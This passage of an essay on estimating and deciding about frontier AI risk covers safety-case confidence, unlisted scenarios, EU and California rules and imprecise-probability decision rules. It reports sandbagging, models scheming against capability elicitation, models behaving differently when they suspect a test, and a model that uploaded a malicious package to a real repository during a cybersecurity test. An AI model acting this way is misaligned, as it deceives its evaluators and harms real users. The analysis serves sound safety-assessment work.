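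If the model could cause severe harm without both abilities, the case underestimates the risk. Suppose the model has a 2% probability of having the necessary stealth and a 10% probability of having the necessary awareness. The probability that it has both is at most 2%, whatever their dependence. But a 5% doubt about whether both are necessary raises the upper bound on the probability that it could cause severe harm to 7%. The published case contains no such numbers and doesn't define severe harm, so a reviewer can't test it with a heavier tail.

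The reviewers judged that the test results moderately support the claim that the model performs poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the relevant abilities in real use. One reason is that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The reviewers considered expressing the strength of the evidence as ratios of probabilities, but decided against publishing figures because the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

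### Attaching a probability to a safety case

An earlier paper, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), did attempt such figures. It examines how confident a decision-maker should be in a claim such as "this system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and distinguishes confidence in an argument from any probability stated in the claim itself. If a forecaster's predictions of a sunny day are wrong one time in 20, people can have 95% confidence in the next prediction, whatever its content.

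The team applied a framework called Assurance 2.0 to a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. This part has seven components, all of which have to hold. The "product" method multiplies their probabilities, which assumes independence. The "sum of doubts" method adds the probabilities that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from 1. This is the sum rule from the section on expert quantiles, so it gives a lower limit on the probability that all seven hold, however the components depend on each other.

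| Confidence in each of seven components | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 99% | 93.2% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

Even 95% confidence overall requires 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such confidence in judgements about future events, and a full safety case would have many more components. For 99.9% confidence overall, the doubt about each of the seven could be no more than about 1 in 7,000.

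The team also used language models as simulated experts to estimate the probability that each of eight known objections to the safety case is correct. Seven of the estimates were between 62% and 73%. The highest was for the objection that attackers could use their own data to make a model more capable than the tests had shown. The lowest, 19%, was for the objection that models might scheme to resist the training that testers use to bring out their full abilities. If these estimates are right, the probability that all eight objections are wrong is at most 27%, however the objections depend on one another, and about 1 in 3,700 if they are independent. Barrett and colleagues expect further work on the safety case to remove or weaken most of the objections.

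Repeated runs differed by only a few percentage points, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate. On a selection of forecasting questions with known answers, the simulated experts were better calibrated than Metaculus forecasts. Objections to a safety case are harder to check, because most never get a clear answer.

Even with good inputs, the formula that combines them can mislead. In 2017, the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined a dozen published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments, including some based on the belief functions described earlier. The papers proposing these methods had typically supported them with an example that gave a sensible answer. Graydon and Holloway changed details of such examples and found, for every method, a case where the answer was implausible. A simple average, for instance, gives 90%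 confidence when nine parts of an argument have full support and the tenth has none, even if the conclusion fails without the tenth part. Graydon and Holloway's results mean that one plausible example is poor evidence for a method, though they don't prove that every such calculation is wrong.

A developer can partly avoid the problem by making a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast "no cyber risk" with the claim that losses have at most a given probability of exceeding a stated amount. The second claim remains true even if a few attacks succeed.

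### Scenarios that nobody listed

Total risk includes scenarios missing from the assessors' list. Adding up lower limits for the listed scenarios still gives a lower limit on total risk, provided that assessors don't count the same harm twice. But the sum of the upper limits is not an upper limit on total risk, because it leaves out the missing scenarios. If nine listed scenarios each have a probability of at most 1%, the probability that at least one of them occurs is at most 9%, but an unlisted tenth could be more likely than all nine together. More cautious estimates for the nine wouldn't account for the tenth.

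The gaps are sometimes visible. DeepMind's framework assesses misuse, misalignment and automated research separately, but its reviewers point out that a human attacker could benefit from a misaligned model. Clymer and colleagues limit their case to one route to harm and use an expert assessment of test results to support the claim that no other route matters.

In *Dark Speculation* (2025), Carpenter and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic AI risk is that analysts miss scenarios, because they tend to imagine only harms that resemble past ones. They propose that one group describe possible catastrophes in detail and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The two groups should work independently, so that doubts about how to price a scenario don't stop anyone from describing it. This would produce a longer list of scenarios, but nobody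 could tell when it was complete.

Comparing independent lists of scenarios gives a rough estimate of how many are missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population, marking the animals in one catch and counting how many reappear in a second. Suppose two teams each list ten scenarios and have five in common. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios, so it may have found about half of all scenarios. That implies about 20 in total, of which the two teams found 15. The estimate is too low if both teams overlook the same obscure scenarios, which is likely if they have read the same literature. It also doesn't show how harmful the missing scenarios are. Reviewers could still collect the data for this with little effort by writing their own list before they read the developer's, which DeepMind's reviewers recommend for other reasons.

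### Models that suspect a test

Test results support a claim about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Clymer and colleagues list this as a separate claim. Part of their evidence was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgement was about 2025 models and becomes weaker as models improve. By August 2026, Anthropic listed as a limitation of its own assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

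As with correlated tests, more clean results don't help if the model might recognise when it is being tested. Suppose there is a 1% probability that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, and would fail in 1% of real uses. Otherwise, its failure probability is 1 in 10,000 in both tests and real use. A model that recognises tests would pass all 3,000 of them, while a model that doesn't would pass them all only 74% of the time. A clean record therefore raises the probability that the model behaves well only in tests from 1% to 1.3%. This possibility alone adds about 1.3 in 10,000 to the expected failure probability in real use, more than the well-behaved model contributes, and further clean tests would increase it.

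Test awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, if it does harmful things because it believes nothing is real. Anthropic examined this possibility after its model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a cybersecurity test. The model repeatedly stated that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic then edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the setting was real, and reran the model from there. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still attacked, so in this case its stated belief was a poor guide to its behaviour. An assessor therefore can't assume that tests overstate the danger because they provoke reckless behaviour, or that they understate it because models are careful when watched.

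### The floor under very small estimates

In the last section's example of a system said to fail at most once in a billion uses, a 1% doubt about the argument outweighed the estimate itself. *Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, gives the general formula. If X is the catastrophe and A is the event that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

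A safety case usually gives only the first probability on the right. The flaw could be in the underlying theory, in the model built on it or in the arithmetic. Physicists made an error in the theory before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because a form of lithium they had considered inert took part in the reaction.

Suppose a safety case puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a million, and the assessors have 95% confidence in the argument. If they know nothing about the risk if the argument is flawed, the overall probability could be anything from about 1 in a million to about 5%. They therefore can't justify an upper bound below about 5%, but the risk itself may be much lower, because a system can be safe even when the argument for its safety is flawed.

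To lower the upper bound, assessors have to limit the risk that remains if the argument fails. If that limit is 1%, the overall upper bound is about 1 in 2,000. For an overall bound of 1 in 100,000 with the same limit, doubt about the argument could be at most 0.09%. If the argument had seven necessary components, the doubt about each could then be about 1 in 7,800.

A second argument for the same claim can help, and Barrett and colleagues suggest studying safety cases that have several. If two arguments each have a 5% chance of being unsound and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%. If we don't know how their flaws are related, that chance could be as high as 5%. Two arguments that use the same test results or the same list of scenarios are likely to share flaws, so a developer who wants to count both has to show that they could not easily fail for the same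 reason.

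## Deciding with a range of probabilities

Suppose a regulator permits a release only if the probability of more than 100 expected deaths a year is at most 5%. In the invented example, the assessors' quantiles put that probability between 0 and 15%, so it is unclear whether the AI model meets the limit. Log-normal curves would give 0.3%, which is within the limit, but the assessors never agreed on those curves. Someone has to decide which end of the range to compare with the limit, and current rules give little guidance.

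### What laws and company frameworks require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers who sign must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, and may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. The estimates can be purely qualitative. One of the chapter's examples is a matrix of "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage", with the figures left blank. Developers define their own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what a model can do. They must also add a safety margin to allow for problems such as tests that miss some of a model's abilities or users who get around the safeguards. The measures on estimating and accepting risk do not set a maximum probability, a required level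 of confidence or a size for the margin.

These measures also require "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues report that nobody agrees on which methods qualify. The underlying obligations took effect in August 2025, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission planned to begin enforcing them a year later.

California's law, SB 53, is more specific about harm. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. In the invented example, the median number of deaths per successful attack is 100, which meets the severity threshold. The median inputs imply one successful attack in 100,000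 years, but the quantiles also allow a probability of up to 55% that attacks succeed more than once every 200 years. The definition doesn't specify how probable such harm must be for the risk to count as "material". Large developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and must publish how they do so.

Company frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, such as a level of hacking skill, instead of probabilities. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies usually compare test results with these thresholds without estimating the actual risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that some developers treat a threshold as a reason to stop and others as a reason to strengthen safeguards. It also found that the frameworks often lack the safety margin that the EU Code requires. In aviation,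 by contrast, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

Ziosi and colleagues also point out that developers tend to judge each risk separately and rarely explain how they would judge the total. Risks that are acceptable one by one can still add up to an unacceptable total.

### Three decision rules and one decision

Suppose the developer can release the model to everyone, restrict it to vetted customers, or delay it. The values below are invented, in arbitrary units, with a delay counted as zero. The model is "dangerous" if L, the expected number of deaths a year, exceeds 100. The last two columns show each option's expected value at the lowest and highest values of p, the probability that the model is dangerous.

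| Option | Value if safe | Value if dangerous | Expected value, p = 0 | Expected value, p = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | −90 | 10 | −5 |
| Restrict | 4 | −46 | 4 | −3.5 |
| Delay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the log-normal figure of 0.3%, releasing the model has an expected value of 9.7 and is clearly the best option. The best option depends on the decision rule if a credal set is used instead.

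Gamma-maximin compares the options' lowest expected values and picks the highest. These are −5, −3.5 and 0, so the developer should delay.

Maximality discards an option only if a single alternative has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set. Releasing is better than delaying if p is below 10% and worse above that. Restricting is better than delaying if p is below 8%, and better than releasing if p is above 12%. No option is worse than another across the whole range, so all three remain.

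E-admissibility keeps the options that are best under at least one distribution. Releasing is best if p is below 10% and delaying is best if p is above it. Restricting is never best, so this rule removes it. A coin toss between releasing and delaying would be worth 5 if the model is safe and −45 if it is dangerous, which beats restricting in both cases. But a developer who won't decide by tossing a coin may still consider restricting a sensible compromise, and maximality keeps it as an option.

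Another rule, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option under the same distribution is smallest. The largest shortfall is 5 for releasing, 6 for restricting and 10 for delaying, so the choice under this rule is to release. Two rules that both sound cautious therefore lead to opposite choices from the same table.

Gamma-maximin can also choose an option that is not best under any distribution. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. Gamma-maximin chooses a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens, because no other bet guarantees as high an expected payoff. But for every probability in the range, some other bet has an expected payoff of at least 2.40. Someone who wants a guarantee may be willing to give up the difference, but someone who believes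 one of the distributions is correct knows a better bet exists.

The three main rules agree on a release if the upper bound on p is below 10%. The assessors therefore only need evidence about whether p is below 10%, not its exact value.

Improving an option can matter more than choosing a decision rule. If stronger vetting changed the value of restricting a dangerous model from −46 to −16, restricting would have an expected value of at least 1 throughout the probability range. Restricting would then be the gamma-maximin choice, and the other two rules would eliminate delay.

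### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues that no decision rule for imprecise probabilities is acceptable. He grants that imprecise probabilities are intuitively appealing. If a stranger pulls toothpaste, a live jellyfish and more toothpaste out of a bag, it seems odd to insist on an exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste. But he thinks the following pair of bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, shows that this intuition is wrong.

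| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |

A person can accept or refuse bet A and, immediately afterwards, bet B. They know about both bets in advance, care only about money and learn nothing about H in between. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is a mistake. A person with a single probability for H never refuses both, because bet A is attractive if that probability is below 60% and bet B is attractive if it is above 40%.

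If the person's probability for H ranges from 10% to 80%, bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B has one between −$7.50 and $10. Rules such as E-admissibility allow the person to refuse either bet, and therefore both.

Elga considers several ways to prevent this. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the interval, 45%, but they would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, which is as precise as the probability they wanted to avoid. Refusing bet A could narrow the interval to 60–80%, but that would be like becoming more confident of rain because they chose to wear a raincoat. The person could plan to accept bet B after refusing bet A. Elga objects that bet B has the same possible payoffs whether or not they refused bet A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

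One reply is that gamma-maximin gives the right answer if the person thinks ahead. If they refused bet A, they would also refuse bet B, because its worst expected value is −$7.50, and they would end up with nothing. If they accepted bet A, they would also accept bet B, because bet A alone has a worst expected value of −$5, while the two bets together guarantee $5. Foreseeing this, they accept bet A. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that this rule escapes his argument, but notes that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information.

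Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves a general version of this reply, assuming that the person expects to choose rationally, remember the first choice and keep the same beliefs about H. He also proves that E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance (a still more permissive rule) allow the person to refuse both bets even under these assumptions. But he doubts that this refutes the rules, because the person never chooses between "both" and "neither", and Elga offers no argument for his requirement beyond its intuitive appeal. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepted that refusing both can be rational.

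Elga's example gives a practical reason to assess linked decisions together. A regulator who applied the worst-case rule to each bet separately would refuse both. The same could happen with two proposals whose risks offset each other, such as a model that helps attackers and a tool that helps stop the same attacks.

### Does the worst case block everything?

Critics of worst-case rules argue that they would prevent any release, because someone can always imagine a disaster. This fairly describes gamma-maximin under complete ignorance, when it compares only the worst possible outcomes. The table avoids the problem by fixing the loss from a dangerous model at 90, although the quantiles hardly limit the mean number of deaths. If the loss were 90,000, releasing would be better than delaying only if p were below about 1 in 9,000, and no expert panel could credibly support such a bound.

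The log-normal estimate of 0.3% is also above 1 in 9,000, so an analyst who used only that distribution would recommend a delay too. The possible loss is large enough that the analyst would delay the release under either rule. Gamma-maximin does not always favour delay, however. The example assumes that a delay has a value of exactly zero. If its value were −6 units, perhaps because it held back a defence against attacks already happening, gamma-maximin would favour restricting the model.

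Point estimates have the opposite weakness. The quantiles are as consistent with 12%, at which a release does more harm than good, as with 0.3%, at which it looks safe by a wide margin. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision. A decision-maker who saw only the 0.3% would have no reason to ask about the shape of the tail.

Decision-makers can use E-admissibility or maximality without blocking the release or hiding their ignorance, but these rules may leave several options open. If the developer then chooses among them, a permissive rule in effect allows the release. For irreversible harm to people who had no say in the decision, the worst-case rule seems the better default, provided that the assessors have first excluded every distribution they can justify excluding. If the result is still unacceptable, the remedy is more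 evidence or a safer option, because switching to a distribution with a thinner tail would lower the estimate without making the release safer.

### What further research is worth

Before paying for more evidence, the developer can ask how much it could improve the decision. With a single distribution, the value of perfect information is the expected value of deciding after learning the truth, minus the expected value of the best decision now. In the example, a developer who knew the truth would release a safe model and delay a dangerous one, for an expected value of 10(1 − p). The best decision now is worth 10 − 100p if p is at most 10%, and zero otherwise. The value of perfect information is therefore

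90p if p ≤ 10%, and 10(1 − p) if p ≥ 10%.

Under the log-normal estimate, the value of learning whether releasing or delaying is right is only 0.27, so research looks almost worthless. Over the whole range of p, this value varies from 0 to 9. It is highest at p = 10%, where releasing and delaying are equally good in expectation and the developer has the most to gain from knowing which is right. An analyst who checked only the two ends of the range would find values of 0 and 8.5 and miss the maximum.

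Iskandar distinguishes this range from the value of information to someone who follows a particular decision rule. Under gamma-maximin, the developer is guaranteed 0 now and at least 8.5 with perfect information, so the information is worth 8.5. The value under gamma-maximin can exceed the top of the range, because the worst distribution before the research may differ from the worst one after it. In one of Iskandar's examples, the range is 0 to 1 but the value under gamma-maximin is 2.

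His main example compares standard care with a treatment that reduces the side effects of chemotherapy. Combining three estimates of the treatment's effect, two of the baseline risk and two of hospital mortality gives twelve distributions, and the credal set also includes all their mixtures. The preferred treatment depends on which distribution in the set is used. Perfect information is worth £329 per patient under the reference distribution, between £84 and £514 across the credal set, and £189 under gamma-maximin.

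| Value needed to justify the research | Reference distribution only | Whole credal set |
|---|---|---|
| £50 | Worthwhile | Worthwhile |
| £250 | Worthwhile | Depends on the distribution |
| £800 | Not worthwhile | Not worthwhile |

These figures are for perfect information, which no real study provides, so they can only show when research isn't worth its cost. A real study may also address the wrong input. In the AI example, 3,000 failed trial attacks lower the 15% bound to 10.5% if the chance of success is independent of the other two inputs. More trials can bring the bound closer to 10% but not below it, because the number of attempts N and the deaths per success H still contribute 5% each. Trial attacks alone are worth nothing to a developer who follows gamma-maximin, because even at 10% the guaranteed value of a release only equals that of a delay. If a study of H also lowered its share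 from 5% to 1%, the bound would be 6.5%, and the guaranteed value of a release would rise to 3.5.

Information can even have a negative value, as Elga noted. Suppose someone holds a bet that wins $15 if the first toss in the earlier example of dilation lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails, for an expected gain of $2.50. Hearing the result of the second toss would widen their probability of heads on the first to the whole range from 0 to 1, and under gamma-maximin they would give up the bet. They would therefore pay up to $2.50 not to hear the result.

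Iskandar proves that free information never has negative value under gamma-maximin if the decision-maker chooses a policy in advance and may ignore the information. The person with the bet could commit to keeping it whatever they hear. Similarly, a developer could write down before a test what it would do after each result, including which results it would ignore. The developer would have to keep to that plan, because if it reconsidered after the test using the same rule, it would face the same problem as the person with the bet who had made no commitment.

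### Which bound for which decision

If the limit is 5% and the range is 0 to 15%, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. A developer that must show the risk is below the limit can't release the model, because the upper bound of 15% is too high. A regulator that may intervene only after showing the risk is above the limit can't act, because the lower bound is zero. The EU Code is closer to the first arrangement, since developers may proceed only after determining that the risk is acceptable. A law that set a maximum probability without assigning the burden of proof would leave such cases undecided.

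Assessors may be able to choose between safeguards without knowing even roughly how large the risk is. Suppose one safeguard prevents half of all successful attacks and another prevents three-quarters, whoever the attacker is. Without safeguards, the mean of L could be anything from almost zero to 400 million deaths a year. The upper bound is 200 million with the first safeguard and 100 million with the second. Interval dominance discards an option only if its whole range is worse than another's, so it can't rank these safeguards, whose ranges overlap. Maximality compares both safeguards under the same distribution. It favors the second, which always leaves half as many expected deaths as the first.

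Assessors do need to know the size of the risk if the second safeguard costs more and they are deciding whether the extra protection is worth the money. The ranking can also depend on the distribution if the safeguards work against different attackers. Suppose the first prevents 80% of deaths from attacks by novices and none from attacks by experts, while the second prevents 50% of both. The first is then better only if novices would cause more than 62.5% of the expected deaths. The assessors would have to find out whether the novices' share is above 62.5%, but they wouldn't need to estimate the total number of deaths.
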